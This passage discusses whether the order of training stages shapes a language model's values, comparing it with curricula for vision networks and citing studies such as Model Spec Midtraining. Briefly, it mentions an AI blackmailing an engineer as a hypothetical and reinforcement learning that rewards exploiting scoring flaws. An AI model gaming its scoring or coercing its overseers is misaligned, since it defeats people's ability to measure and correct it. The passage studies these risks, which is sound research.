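The case for the analogy is strongest where a network could fit its training data in more than one way. In a sharp photograph of a cat, shape and texture both indicate the right label, so the data don't determine which one the network relies on, but what it learned earlier might. Examples of good conduct are ambiguous in a similar way. An AI that refuses to blackmail an engineer might be respecting people, obeying the law or following a narrow rule about blackmail, and these would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

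Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that an earlier training stage can affect how a model resolves such ambiguity. Between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on documents about a "Model Spec", a statement of how a developer wants its models to behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. This is the best evidence for the analogy because only the earlier training differed.

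But those two models differed in what they were trained on, not in the order of their training stages. The result shows that the content of an earlier stage matters, but not that the documents had to come first, because a model trained on them during fine-tuning might have ended up with the same values.

The analogy is also loose because the two kinds of curriculum change different things over time. The vision curriculum starts by blurring every picture, then gradually restores the lost information. The language experiments change the subject matter, from one language to another or from general text to discussions of good conduct. This is closer to Smith and Slone's natural curriculum of faces and then objects than to poor acuity.

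For safety, as for vision, exposure to difficult material may matter more than the order in which it appears. In the experiments by Sam and colleagues, the model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining, when tested with ordinary sampling. Similarly, networks trained only on sharp images do badly on blurred ones. Both results favour including difficult material at some point in training, but neither shows that it must come early.

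The most serious objection is that what a model learns early may not survive later training that rewards something else. Vision networks kept features learned from grey pictures, which remained useful in colour, but lost their tolerance of blur when sharp pictures rewarded fine detail. A model's early values might likewise survive as long as later training is compatible with them. The danger is training that conflicts with them, such as reinforcement learning that rewards a model for exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit such flaws when its training encourages it.
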